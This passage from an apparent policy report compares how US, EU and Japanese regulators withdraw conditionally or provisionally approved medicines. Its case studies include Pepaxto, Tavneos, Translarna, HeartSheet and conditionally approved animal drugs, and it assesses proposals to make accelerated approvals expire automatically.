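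EMA's committee on human medicines took a different view of the same trial and recommended approval in June 2022. The European Commission authorised the drug that August under the name Pepaxti. This was a full authorisation, so it does not need the annual renewal that a conditional one does. The European indication excludes patients whose disease returned within three years of a stem cell transplant, the group whose survival results looked most worrying.

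The regulators differed partly because they faced different questions. FDA had to decide whether to keep an existing approval that included patients whom the drug might harm, while the European committee could choose a narrower group from the start. They also disagreed about the evidence. The subgroup result is biologically plausible, since Pepaxto damages bone marrow and might make later treatment harder to tolerate. But researchers who search a failed trial for groups that did well will often find one by chance. A new trial in the patients whom Europe included would settle the question much better than further analysis of OCEAN.

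### Why most companies give way

FDA rarely has to revoke an approval over a company's objection. Its regulations provide a simpler way to end an approval, in which the agency tells the company that the drug's problems are serious enough to justify removal and the company waives its right to a hearing. Fortune reports that drug makers had typically withdrawn drugs after FDA made clear it intended to order their removal.

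In late 2020, FDA's cancer centre began reviewing drugs that had kept their accelerated approvals after a failed confirmatory trial. By March 2021, companies had agreed to withdraw four of these approvals without FDA having to begin formal proceedings. Bristol Myers Squibb withdrew Opdivo and Merck withdrew Keytruda for small cell lung cancer, while AstraZeneca withdrew Imfinzi and Roche withdrew Tecentriq for certain patients with bladder cancer.

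The following month FDA took six more uses of these drugs to a three-day public meeting of its cancer advisers, who voted to keep four. Merck and Bristol Myers Squibb soon agreed to withdraw the other two, Keytruda for stomach cancer and Opdivo on its own for liver cancer. Roche later withdrew two uses of Tecentriq that the advisers had voted to keep. The last two, both for Keytruda, later received full approval for narrower groups of patients. Public review therefore led companies to withdraw four of the six uses without a contested case, and waiting longer on the other two was justified for at least some patients.

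These companies had little reason to fight over single uses of drugs that had many others, and they needed FDA's cooperation on many future applications. A legal dispute would also have drawn doctors' attention to a failed trial of a drug they prescribed for other cancers. Makena's owners and Oncopeptides had more reason to resist, because withdrawal would end all sales of Makena, and Oncopeptides was a small company with few other drugs.

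A contest takes a lot of FDA's time as well. Richard Pazdur, then head of its cancer centre, complained that the Pepaxto withdrawal took more than 60 meetings, even though the company had already stopped selling the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says*. Staff preparing such a case have less time to review new drugs or chase other overdue trials. Marks was more positive about the new procedure, and Pink Sheet quotes him saying that everyone involved "knew what needed to happen at the right times". Both could easily be right, because a clearer sequence of steps does not much reduce the work of assembling the evidence and answering the company's arguments.

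This burden gives some support to the critics' view that officials avoid cases they would have to fight, and it gives a determined company some bargaining power. FDA upheld CDER's proposal in all three cases, so there is less support for the idea that a full hearing protects useful drugs. However, CDER probably pursues only its strongest cases, so these three decisions do not show that it would be right about drugs with more ambiguous results.

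### Tavneos and the withdrawal of a full approval

The maker of Tavneos, the drug for rare autoimmune diseases whose safety study was struggling to recruit patients, decided to fight the drug's withdrawal as sales were growing. Tavneos has a regular approval, so FDORA's procedure for accelerated approvals does not apply. CDER has to use the older general procedure for withdrawing a drug, which includes an opportunity for a formal hearing.

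On 16 January 2026, FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily. Amgen, which had bought the drug's developer, ChemoCentryx, kept selling it, and in April CDER formally proposed withdrawal. FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* alleges that staff who knew which patients had received the drug manipulated the main trial's results to make it look effective. CDER also says that ChemoCentryx hid the original, less favourable analysis, and that the agency did not learn of this until more than three years after approval. Separately, CDER reports serious liver injuries, some of them fatal.

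Amgen opposes the withdrawal of Tavneos. On 23 July, Amgen (2026) asked FDA to rule in its favour without a hearing or, failing that, to hold one. Vasculitis Foundation's *TAVNEOS® (avacopan) Update* (2026) describes Amgen's evidence. The company paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess the trial's main outcomes without knowing which treatment each patient had received, which directly addresses the alleged manipulation. Amgen also submitted an analysis of 71 studies of ordinary medical practice, in which 87% of patients were in remission after six months. This is much weaker evidence that Tavneos works than the reassessment, because patients take it with other effective drugs and many would have gone into remission without it.

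The foundation, which represents patients, has asked FDA for a public hearing. It argues that the existing alternatives, especially long courses of steroids, also cause serious harm. It also says that some doctors have already stopped prescribing Tavneos because of the uncertainty. A slow decision can therefore harm patients whichever side is right, since some may keep taking an ineffective drug or others may lose a useful one.

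Amgen (2026) reported that Tavneos sales reached $150 million in the second quarter of 2026, when CDER proposed withdrawal, up 36% from a year earlier. At that rate, each month of delay brings Amgen about $50 million in sales.

The European Union has moved faster. Its regulators learned of the problem with the trial data in January 2026, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings* (2026). EMA's *Tavneos* explains that the agency's committee recommended revocation on 25 June because the benefits were "no longer proven to outweigh" the risks. The Commission revoked the authorisation on 4 August. Tavneos had a full authorisation in the EU too, so annual renewal cannot explain the speed. The European procedure includes a scientific review but no formal trial-like hearing before the final decision.

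Canada is removing the drug too, after a review of additional evidence. The New England Journal of Medicine had retracted the paper on the main trial in June 2026. Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* tells doctors not to start new patients on the drug, but allows existing patients to obtain it until 22 May 2027 while they change treatment. This approach reduces one of the harms of withdrawal, the sudden loss of a treatment, while keeping new patients off the drug as the argument continues.

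In the United States, Tavneos was still on sale in late November 2026, more than ten months after FDA first asked Amgen to withdraw it. FDA had announced neither a hearing nor a final decision. The commissioner makes that decision, and the person in that post has changed during the case. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported the latest change on 1 December.

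### How far the faster procedure has been tested

FDA has completed only one case under FDORA's procedure, the withdrawal of Pepaxto. Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures* notes that this case moved from proposal to final order faster than the other two contested cases, and suggests that the new rules helped. They probably did, since Marks received the case in August 2023 and held the appeal meeting less than two months later, whereas Makena's owners waited two years for a hearing.

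But the comparison with Makena exaggerates the improvement. Avastin's case took 11 months under the old rules, only about three and a half months longer than Pepaxto's. Most of the time in Pepaxto's case passed after the appeal meeting, when Marks took almost five months to decide. A deadline for that decision could have made the procedure faster still, but FDORA does not set one.

The larger delay came before the procedure began. CDER took 26 months after receiving the first OCEAN results to propose withdrawal, longer than in either earlier case. Much of this delay was due to Oncopeptides changing its mind, and CDER may also have waited for Congress to pass the new law. Even so, a faster appeal would not shorten the time officials take to decide whether to propose withdrawal.

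Pepaxto was also relatively easy to remove. Oncopeptides had earned nothing from it in the United States since October 2021, so the company did not profit from delay. Outside advisers had already discussed OCEAN, so FDA did not need another meeting. The trial had also suggested that the drug might shorten lives, and patients had other treatments. A profitable drug with many loyal patients, whose trial was disappointing but did not suggest harm, would be much harder to remove.

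FDA has also not used the new procedure against a company whose confirmatory trial is only late. The law allows this if the company has not been diligent, but diligence is harder to judge than the result of a finished trial, especially when few patients are available to enroll. In 2010, under the old rules, FDA proposed to withdraw the blood-pressure drug ProAmatine because nobody had confirmed its benefit. Patients and doctors protested, and FDA left the drug on sale. Even with better evidence from FDORA's progress reports, officials would be withdrawing a drug that might work.

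## Annual renewal in the European Union

In the European Union, a company with a conditional marketing authorisation has to apply every year to keep it. In the United States, the FDA has to build a case to end an accelerated approval, which took years with Makena and Pepaxto. If US withdrawals are rare because nobody wants the trouble of starting one, annual renewal should help, because officials have to review each drug regardless and it stays authorised only if they decide in its favour again. The requirement makes little difference, though, if they always approve the renewal.

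### How a renewal works

According to *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*, by Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues, a company must apply to renew its one-year conditional authorisation at least six months before it expires and include an interim report on its specific obligations. If the European Commission authorises a drug on 1 January, the first application is due by about the end of June. Unless the confirmatory trial was well advanced at approval, this first report can provide little evidence about whether the drug works.

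EMA's committee on human medicines then reassesses the drug. It can keep or change the existing obligations, add a new study, or recommend against renewal. After a negative opinion, the company can ask the committee to re-examine the case. The Commission makes the final decision, which applies in every member state, but it can first send the opinion back to the committee. The drug stays on sale until the Commission decides.

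Annual renewal stops once the company has met all its obligations and EMA supports a standard authorisation, which is valid for five years and renewable. The Commission can change, suspend or revoke a conditional authorisation if the company does not meet its obligations.

### One-year terms and four-year trials

EMA's review of the scheme's first ten years covers the 30 conditional authorisations that the Commission granted between July 2006 and June 2016. By the end of that period, 11 had converted to standard authorisations and 17 were still conditional. Companies had withdrawn the other two, both pandemic flu vaccines, for commercial reasons. The Commission had not revoked or suspended any.

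The 11 conversions took a median of 4.2 years. The cancer drug Sutent took less than six months, while Vectibix, also a cancer drug, took just over seven years. Judging by how long each stayed conditional, these 11 drugs alone went through about 40 renewals. Renewal was routine in the first decade of the one-year term, and regulators did not refuse it for any of the 30 drugs.

Regulators never expected the evidence within a year, so routine renewal is not necessarily a rubber stamp. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) studied 26 more recent cancer drugs in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*. The drugs' final obligations fell due a median of almost four years after authorisation, and more than five years after it for nine of them. A company with a four-year trial has to renew several times before anyone can know the result, so refusing renewal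 in the second year would make no sense unless something had gone wrong.

Manellari and colleagues note that conversion takes much longer than the one-year term and conclude that the scheme is "still far from optimized". But the scheme is better judged by whether companies finish their studies by the deadlines regulators set, and by what happens at renewal if they don't, than by the one-year term.

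### What happens to the deadlines

Regulators often postpone the due dates for companies' obligations. EMA's review found that 24 of 83 obligations (29%) had been postponed, 11 of them by more than a year. The longest extension, for a study of the lymphoma drug Adcetris, was five years. Recruitment was difficult because the disease was rare and patients could already get the drug. The thyroid cancer drug Caprelsa received an extension almost as long, also because of slow recruitment. Some delays had favourable causes, such as patients living longer than expected, which meant researchers had to wait longer for enough deaths to compare the groups.

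Bloem, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues (2019) examined many of the same drugs in *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines*. They followed 69 obligations on 26 medicines and found 39 changes to 27 of the obligations. Only four changes substantially altered what the company had to do. The total of 39 combines new deadlines with new descriptions of the work, but EMA's figures suggest that deadlines changed more often. EMA counted 24 obligations with later deadlines and 12 with changed content, nine of them changed in minor ways.

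Bloem and colleagues found that companies submitted data late for 55% of obligations, while EMA found that only four of 57 completed obligations were more than a month late. The main reason for the difference is probably that EMA measured lateness against the deadline in force when the data arrived, including any extension, so a study finished five years after its original deadline could count as on time. EMA also counted data as on time if they arrived within a month of the deadline.

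Regulators can also relax a company's evidence requirements at a renewal. The makers of Diacomit, a drug for a severe childhood epilepsy, originally had to run a randomised trial against placebo. The research consortium broke up, approvals for the trial were slow, and new data suggested that the trial would not answer the question. At a renewal, the committee accepted observational data instead, and Diacomit got its standard authorisation after seven years. These data may have been the best available, but they were much weaker evidence than regulators had first asked for.

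Renewals can also make an approval's terms stricter. New data made the committee less confident that trials of Vectibix combined with other drugs could show whether it worked alone, so at a renewal the committee required another trial of the drug by itself. FDA, by contrast, has no fixed date on which it must reconsider whether a confirmatory trial is still the right one.

There is little sign that the yearly review makes companies meet their obligations sooner than in the United States. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared the same kinds of obligations in both places as of December 2018 and found that, for cancer drugs with early approvals, the median delay was six months in Europe and zero in the United States. The American figures look better than they should because the FDA had released companies from some obligations and counted these as fulfilled on time.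 The study also covered few drugs. Still, if annual renewal strongly encouraged companies to finish on time, Europe would probably have had shorter delays.

Companies seem to have become less wary of the scheme. BioCentury's *Fewer obligations, increased uptake of Europe’s conditional approval pathway* (2021) describes an early perception that annual renewals and tight deadlines made companies prefer a standard application. In EMA's first decade, companies had requested a conditional authorisation from the start in only 14 of 30 successful cases, compared with 18 of 26 among the cancer drugs that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues studied. Better advice from EMA or other factors could explain the change, but companies evidently do not regard the yearly renewal as a serious threat to their sales.

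### Newer counts of conversions and endings

The Commission had granted 89 conditional authorisations by the end of 2023, almost half of them in the previous four years, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. Many are too recent to have reached an outcome.

Manellari and colleagues counted 71 conditional authorisations up to November 2022, excluding vaccines. Thirty-three had converted to standard authorisations and three had ended while still conditional, so about half remained conditional. A fourth drug, Arzerra, left the market after conversion. Of these four drugs, only Lartruvo was withdrawn because it did not work. The companies gave commercial reasons for the other three.

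Manellari and colleagues also found that 4.2% of conditional authorisations had been withdrawn, compared with 16.3% of standard ones. Standard authorisations include many older drugs, which companies have had more time to withdraw when sales declined, so the difference does not show that conditionally authorised drugs are better.

For the 26 cancer drugs authorised between 2017 and 2022, Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues report the position at the end of March 2025:

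| Status | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still conditional | 14 | 54% |
| Converted to a standard authorisation | 10 | 38% |
| Ended | 2 | 8% |

The two that ended were Blenrep, for multiple myeloma, after a recommendation not to renew it, and Gavreto, for lung cancer, at the company's request. Of the 14 still conditional, ten had not yet reached the last deadline in the study's records. The other four had passed it by one month to three years. Their trials may still have been finished, since a company can deliver its data on time and then wait for a decision or receive a further obligation.

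Approvals had ended for two of the 12 drugs with an outcome (17%). Among American cancer approvals from 2013 to 2022, withdrawals made up about a third of resolved cases. The European share could easily rise to that level, since one more ending would bring it to 23%, but there are also reasons to expect fewer endings in Europe.

European and American withdrawal counts measure different things. All 26 European drugs were new active substances, and 24 had only one approved use, so ending an authorisation usually removes the whole product. Many American withdrawals, such as those of Keytruda and Opdivo, remove only a single use, which companies give up more readily than a whole product.

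EMA may also stop more weak drugs before approval. In the scheme's first decade, 30 applications for conditional authorisation succeeded, and 22 failed after regulators had considered one. In 19 of the 22, the committee did not accept that the benefits outweighed the risks, and it explicitly doubted that the company could supply the missing data in only one of those. The other three applications were for drugs to be used together. They were withdrawn because of bad news from ongoing trials, after they had already received a positive opinion. If the process had moved slightly faster, the EU would have authorised the drugs and then had to decide whether to remove them.

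European regulators also had less reason to worry that required trials would never start. Of the 77 clinical studies they required in the first decade, 48 were already under way when the committee gave its opinion.

Twenty-six of the 28 main studies supporting approval of the more recent cancer drugs had no comparison group, and all 28 relied on surrogate endpoints. Only three of the 18 drugs that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues could score showed a substantial benefit on the European cancer society's scale. The fact that few EU conditional approvals have ended is therefore weak evidence that EMA picks better drugs than FDA does.

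### Lartruvo and the first revocation

Lartruvo received a conditional authorisation in November 2016 for soft tissue sarcoma, a group of cancers that includes tumours of muscle and fat. In a randomised early-stage trial, patients who took it with the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin lived longer than those on doxorubicin alone. Eli Lilly, the sponsor, had to submit results from a larger trial by January 2020 to confirm this.

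The larger trial randomly assigned 509 patients to Lartruvo or placebo, both given with doxorubicin. It found no survival benefit, and Lilly reported this to EMA in January 2019, a year before the deadline. That month the Commission asked EMA to review the authorisation. In April the committee concluded that the drug did not work, and in July the Commission revoked the authorisation, the first time it had revoked a conditional one.

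Regulators removed Lartruvo six months after the news that its confirmatory trial had failed, using a special review instead of waiting for the annual renewal. The case was unusually easy because the trial was already running at the time of approval, its result was clear, and by April Lilly was preparing to withdraw the drug worldwide. The speed of the removal owed more to these circumstances than to the approval's one-year term.

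### Translarna's ten years of renewals

Translarna is a better test of renewal, because the evidence was ambiguous for years and the company fought to keep it on the market. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy caused by a particular type of mutation, in patients who can still walk. According to EMA's *Translarna*, it received conditional authorisation on 31 July 2014.

The required study of Translarna was ready for the November 2016 renewal. The committee concluded that the study had not produced comprehensive data confirming that the benefits outweighed the risks. Despite this result, the committee recommended a new obligation to gather more data, and Translarna stayed on sale.

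Almost seven years later, in September 2023, the committee recommended against renewal. PTC Therapeutics, the sponsor, appealed, and the committee confirmed its opinion in January 2024. The Commission then declined to adopt it. According to Action Duchenne's *PTC Therapeutics announces European Commission returns Translarna opinion to CHMP for re-evaluation*, the Commission wanted the committee to consider further all the evidence, including patient registries and data from ordinary medical practice.

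The committee reviewed additional data, consulted a group of experts and came to the same conclusion in June 2024. It reached that conclusion again in October, Muscular Dystrophy UK reports. In a statement reproduced by MedicalBrief, EMA said the drug's effectiveness had not been confirmed, even in the patients it had expected to respond best. On 28 March 2025 the Commission decided not to renew the authorisation, almost ten years and eight months after granting it.

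The committee also said in that statement that the data were now "comprehensive", although in 2016 it had judged them incomplete and asked for another study. Asking for another study after an inconclusive result is reasonable in a fatal disease with few treatments, but it tends to keep drugs with weak evidence on the market longer. A company whose studies keep producing unclear results can go on selling its drug for longer than one whose trial fails outright, as Lartruvo's did.

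Even with a yearly decision required, about 18 months passed between the first negative opinion and the end of the authorisation, and PTC could keep selling the drug throughout. The FDA took less time from proposal to removal for Pepaxto and Avastin, but more for Makena.

Some patients could still get Translarna afterwards. In its *Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025), PTC Therapeutics told families that individual EU countries might be able to allow access, and argued that this possibility "speaks to its safety, benefit and lack of alternative treatments". The lack of alternatives is a plausible reason for an exception, but a legal route to a drug is not evidence that it works. Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna* notes that the drug also remained approved in the United Kingdom, which now makes its own approval decisions.

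### Drugs that lost approval in both places

Comparing the same drug in Europe and the United States removes some of the differences between the two sets of approvals. Lartruvo, Blenrep, Gavreto and the liver drug Ocaliva each lost a conditional approval in Europe and an accelerated approval in the United States. The Commission revoked Ocaliva's conditional authorisation in 2024, while the FDA still allowed the drug to be sold.

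| Drug | Use lost in the EU | End in the EU | Use lost in the US | End in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lartruvo | Soft tissue sarcoma | July 2019 (revocation) | Soft tissue sarcoma | February 2020 |
| Blenrep | Multiple myeloma | December 2023 (non-renewal) | Multiple myeloma | February 2023 |
| Gavreto | Lung cancer | October 2024 (company's request) | Medullary thyroid cancer | July 2023 |
| Ocaliva | Chronic liver disease | 2024 (revocation) | Chronic liver disease | 2025 (withdrawal at FDA's request) |

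Lartruvo's European approval ended about six months after the negative result, and its US approval ended 13 months after it. The practical difference was smaller, because Lilly had announced by April 2019 that it planned to withdraw the drug, and the dates on FDA's list can lag well behind the decision.

By contrast, the American system appears to have been faster with Blenrep. The two regulators approved the drug within three weeks of each other in August 2020, but the American approval ended about ten months before the European one, by the date that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues give. Companies generally report important trial results to both regulators at about the same time, so this gap is a fair guide to which system was faster, even without an exact date for when the regulators learned of the unfavourable results.

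Gavreto cannot be used to compare speed because it lost different uses in the two places. Europe was first to remove both Lartruvo and Ocaliva, and it did so by revoking their approvals rather than refusing to renew them. Three drugs are too few to establish which system is usually faster, but Blenrep shows that yearly renewal does not guarantee earlier withdrawal.

The table also leaves out drugs on which the regulators disagreed, and these might reveal more about how strict each regulator is. Pepaxto, for example, lost its American approval but has a full authorisation in Europe. Drugs that failed in both places will tend to be those with the clearest evidence against them, for which the form of the approval probably matters least.

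### The 2026 reform

The EU has revised its medicines laws, but the annual renewal remains in place for now. The reform enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Most of it will apply only from late 2028, as the Commission's health department explains in *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026). The Commission plans to adopt further rules on conditional authorisations by then, so the details of renewal could still change.

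Mondaq's *EU regulatory reform for medicinal products* explains that, under the reform, a standard EU authorisation will normally last indefinitely instead of needing renewal after five years. The Commission will still be able to limit an authorisation to five years if it has safety concerns. Companies will also have more scope to obtain conditional authorisations.

The reform is stricter about emergencies. The final compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures* (2026) creates a temporary authorisation that will lapse when the Commission declares the emergency over. Companies will have to replace it with a standard or conditional authorisation once they have enough data.

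## Approvals with a fixed end date

Translarna stayed on sale in Europe for more than ten years partly because the EU does not limit how often a conditional authorisation can be renewed. By contrast, Japan approves some cell and gene therapies for at most seven years, and the United States approves some animal drugs for at most five. To keep selling its product after that, a company has to prove that the product works.

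### Japan's scheme for cell and gene therapies

Japan created conditional and time-limited approval in 2014. *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) traces it to an economic growth policy meant to make the country a world leader in treatments based on living cells.

The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) reviews the products, and the health ministry decides whether to approve them. Under the legal test set out in PMDA guidance, the product must be heterogeneous, as living cells from different people tend to be. Regulators must also be able to predict that it will work, and its side effects must not be so severe that they would make it worthless. After approval, the company collects data on treated patients and applies again before the term ends. Regulators then reassess the product.

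By March 2026 Japan had approved eight products this way. Three of them have reached the end of their terms.

### HeartSheet's nine years

The first was Terumo's HeartSheet, a treatment for severe heart failure. Technicians grew cells from the patient's thigh muscle into thin sheets, and surgeons opened the chest and placed five sheets on the heart. In September 2015 the ministry approved it for five years, based on a trial of seven patients with no comparison group. Six months after the operation, the heart's pumping ability was unchanged in five patients and worse in the other two. Hakariya and colleagues note that, of the first four products in the scheme, only HeartSheet was approved without any reported improvement.

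Terumo had to supply data on 60 patients and 120 controls. Halfway through the term it had recruited fewer than ten patients, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. In January 2019 the ministry extended the term by three years because contracts with hospitals had taken longer to arrange than expected. Terumo applied for full approval on 7 September 2023, in the last month of the extended term.

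The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) compares 49 HeartSheet patients with 102 controls. Another 11 patients had given muscle tissue but never received the sheets, mostly because their cells failed quality tests. Terumo had designed the study assuming that 95% of HeartSheet patients and 75% of controls would not die of heart disease within two years. Instead, the estimated rate of such deaths was 90% higher with HeartSheet. The 95% confidence interval ran from 20% lower to 340% higher, so the study could not establish whether the treatment helped or harmed.

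The study was not randomised, and the controls were on average ten years older. Before researchers adjusted for such differences, 20% of HeartSheet patients had died of any cause, compared with 28% of controls. Symptoms also improved more in the HeartSheet group, but patients and doctors knew who had had the operation, which can easily influence how they rate symptoms. PMDA had accepted this design in 2015. A randomised trial would have given a clearer answer, though it would have been hard to recruit for.

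In July 2024 the ministry's advisers concluded that HeartSheet's efficacy had not been demonstrated, and Terumo decided the next day to stop selling it. *HeartSheet's Conditional Approval to Be Withdrawn as Early as August* (Pharma Japan, 2024) shows that the approval was still in force about ten months after its extended term was due to end. In Japan, as in Europe, a company that applies in time can evidently keep its approval while regulators consider the application.

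The fixed term made HeartSheet easier to remove than Makena or Pepaxto. Terumo had to prove a benefit to keep the approval, so regulators could reject HeartSheet on an inconclusive result without building a case against it. Hakariya and colleagues consider the rejection scientifically fair but question whether HeartSheet should have been approved at all. HeartSheet still kept its approval for almost nine years, much longer than the median of 3.8 years for American cancer indications that end in withdrawal.

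### Collategene, Stemirac and the products still waiting

Collategene, a gene therapy from the company AnGes, treats leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries. It had better early evidence than HeartSheet, including a randomised, placebo-controlled trial. Ulcers shrank in all 11 patients who received the drug and in two of five on placebo. The ministry approved it in March 2019 for five years.

Data collected after approval did not reproduce these results. Akinai (2026), in *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承*, reports that AnGes withdrew its application for full approval and that the conditional approval ended on 27 June 2024, three months after the original five years had run out. This was close to expiry, since the ministry did not have to reject the product, but the approval ended because the company withdrew its application.

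Stemirac, for spinal cord injury, is the scheme's first success. Doctors take stem cells from the patient's bone marrow, multiply them and return them through a drip. The ministry approved it in December 2018 for the full seven years. In the trial before approval, 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a scale of injury severity. But the trial had no comparison group, and some patients recover partly without such treatment, so it could not show how much of the improvement was due to the cells.

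Nipro, the manufacturer of Stemirac, ran a larger follow-up study. It compared 27 patients with the most severe grade of injury with 54 controls from outside the study, and 63 patients with less severe injuries with 125 controls. Nipro applied for full approval in November 2025, six weeks before the term ended. An advisory panel supported the application on 15 October 2026, and the health minister said Stemirac would be the first product to complete the scheme. Akinai notes that the panel met in private and that the results were still unpublished three days later. Until they are published, it is hard to judge how demanding a test Stemirac passed.

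The other five products have deadlines between 2028 and 2032. Delytact treats brain cancer, Akuugo treats paralysis after a brain injury, and Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The two newest, ReHeart for heart failure and Amchepry for Parkinson's disease, are the world's first products made from iPS cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed so they can develop into other cell types.

The ReHeart trial treated eight patients and the Amchepry trial seven, and neither had a comparison group. In April 2026 the Japanese watchdog group Yakugai Ombudsperson (薬害オンブズパースン会議) asked the ministry to revoke both approvals and rethink the scheme. ReHeart, like HeartSheet, is a cell sheet for the heart, so it is understandable to worry that it will repeat HeartSheet's history, but it uses a different kind of cell that may work better.

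Part of a fixed term can pass before the company is able to collect any data from commercial patients, as happened with Akuugo. The ministry approved it in July 2024 but barred its maker, SanBio, from shipping it until the company had shown that the commercial product matched the cells used in the trial. PMDA records that the ministry lifted this condition in December 2025, sixteen months after the approval.

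### Conditional approval of animal drugs

The American scheme for animal drugs is stricter on paper. Congress created it in 2004 for rare conditions and less common species, such as goats and fish, and extended it in 2018 to some serious diseases of common animals. The company must prove before approval that the drug is safe, but needs to show only a "reasonable expectation" that it works. Under *21 USC 360ccc*, the approval lasts one year and the FDA can renew it up to four times. The law allows an extension beyond five years only in specified circumstances.

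GAO's *Animal Drugs* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, follows all 15 drugs that FDA conditionally approved up to September 2025. At the end of January 2026, seven were still waiting for a final decision. The other eight had reached an outcome:

| Drug | Use | Conditional approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquaflor-CA1 | Bacterial disease in catfish | April 2007 | Full approval, 2012 |
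| Kinavet-CA1 | Mast cell tumours in dogs | January 2012 | Expired, 2017 |
| Paccal Vet-CA1 | Certain carcinomas in dogs | February 2014 | Withdrawn by sponsor, 2017 |
| Tanovea-CA1 | Lymphoma in dogs | December 2016 | Full approval, 2021 |
| Baytril 100-CA1 | Tick-borne disease in cattle | April 2020 | Sponsor asked for withdrawal, March 2023 |
| Laverdia-CA1 | Lymphoma in dogs | January 2021 | Full approval, December 2025 |
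| KBroVet-CA1 | Epilepsy in dogs | January 2021 | Full approval, January 2026 |
| Vetmedin-CA1 | Delaying heart failure in dogs | June 2022 | Full approval, December 2025 |

KBroVet received full approval five days before its five years of conditional approval ran out, and Laverdia 24 days before. The next drug to reach the limit is Canalevia, which treats diarrhoea in dogs on chemotherapy. Its five years end on 21 December 2026.

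Seven of the eight companies that GAO interviewed said five years was too short. Some diseases progress slowly, and the company has to submit its final application 180 days before the deadline, which leaves about four and a half years for the research. Companies benefit from a longer term, but a national veterinary association also objected to the limit. It pointed out that when an approval lapses, the animals still need treatment, and pharmacies may start selling their own versions of the drug, which nobody has tested for quality.

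Some trials are also difficult for reasons outside a company's control. In September 2025 FDA conditionally approved Dectomax for cattle infested with screwworm, a fly larva that eats living flesh. The fly had been eradicated from the United States, so the drug's sponsor, Zoetis, could not test it there on naturally infested animals. The early evidence for the drug came from 18 studies in South America in the 1990s.

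GAO asked Congress to consider lengthening the limit. It contrasted the scheme with the Department of Agriculture's conditional licences for animal vaccines, which have no statutory limit and can be renewed indefinitely in special circumstances. Indefinite renewal can keep a useful vaccine available, but there is no assurance that proof will ever arrive. GAO's evidence does not establish that a longer limit would bring many more drugs to market, because companies also complained about small markets and the cost of meeting manufacturing standards. Catfish are the only minor species to have received a conditionally approved drug since 2004.

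### What actually ended the approvals

If Stemirac counts as a success, 11 products in the two schemes have reached an outcome, and five of them failed to win full approval. Of those five, only Kinavet is recorded as having lost its approval directly through automatic expiry. Japanese regulators rejected HeartSheet after a review, AnGes gave up on Collategene, and the sponsors of Paccal Vet and Baytril withdrew their drugs before the five years were over.

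The end date still seems to have influenced companies. Terumo and Nipro both applied in the final weeks of their terms, and two of the animal drugs received full approval in the final month. A company that cannot produce the evidence in time also has little reason to keep paying for studies, so the deadline may have prompted some of the voluntary exits. However, GAO does not give the reasons for those exits, and poor sales could explain them equally well.

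The failure rate, five in 11, is about twice the 23% for resolved accelerated approvals of cancer drugs. This fits the critics' prediction that more unproven drugs leave the market where approvals expire. But the sample is tiny, and a cell therapy approved on evidence from seven patients was always more likely to fail than a typical cancer drug, so the comparison offers only slight support for putting an end date on accelerated approvals.

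### The proposal to make accelerated approvals expire

In 2022 Congress considered setting an end date for accelerated approvals. On 7 March Frank Pallone, the Democratic chair of the committee responsible for FDA, introduced the *Accelerated Approval Integrity Act of 2022* in the House. Under the bill, a new accelerated approval would have expired one year after the target date for completing the confirmatory trial, and no later than five years after the approval began. The approval would continue if a trial had verified the benefit, or if the health secretary determined that the company had made "adequate progress" towards completing its studies.

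The consumer group Public Citizen supported the bill in its *Letter to Congress Regarding Legislation That Would Change the FDA's Accelerated-Approval Program* and urged the committee to oppose a Republican alternative, the Accelerating Access for Patients Act. BioSpace's *Accelerated Approval Integrity Act Could Remove Therapies Before They Prove Merit* warned that patients could lose good drugs whose trials could not finish in the time allowed. PharmTech (2022) raised the concern that small companies might struggle to pay for the early trials that the bill let FDA demand.

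Pallone's bill did not get past his committee. Later that year, the House and Senate bills to renew FDA's power to charge companies fees included changes to accelerated approval, but not automatic expiry. RAPS quotes a group of health policy experts who called these provisions "weaker versions" of Pallone's. FDORA, which passed that December, also omitted automatic expiry and required progress reports half as often as Pallone had proposed.

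Negotiators' reasons for dropping the clause are less clear than the objections to it. They most likely dropped it because the legislation needed support from both parties, and automatic expiry was the most far-reaching part of a bill that had a Republican rival.

The objection about slow trials is serious. More than half of the older cancer approvals that have converted to full approval since September 2024 took over five years. Under a five-year limit, many of these drugs would probably have needed an exemption to stay on the market. The limit would be harder still on a drug such as Forzinity, which treats an extremely rare disease.

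Pallone's reply was already in the bill, which let a company keep its approval if it was making adequate progress. Critics on the other side thought this was too generous, and Citeline's *US FDA Accelerated Approvals Could Expire Under New Legislation* called it a "big loophole". The bill did not define adequate progress or limit how long the exemption could last. The exemption also depended on whether the company was completing its studies, not on their results. Zepzelca would probably have qualified in early 2022, a year after its first deadline, because its second confirmatory trial had just begun.

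Even a generous exemption would have required an official to decide by a certain date that the company deserved more time. But Translarna's repeated renewals suggest that regulators will keep granting extensions if the law lets them. HeartSheet's extension worked better because it had a stated reason and a new end date, and Terumo had to produce its results before that date. But because of the extension, surgeons kept opening patients' chests for three more years to apply an unproven treatment.

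## Emergency authorizations after the emergency

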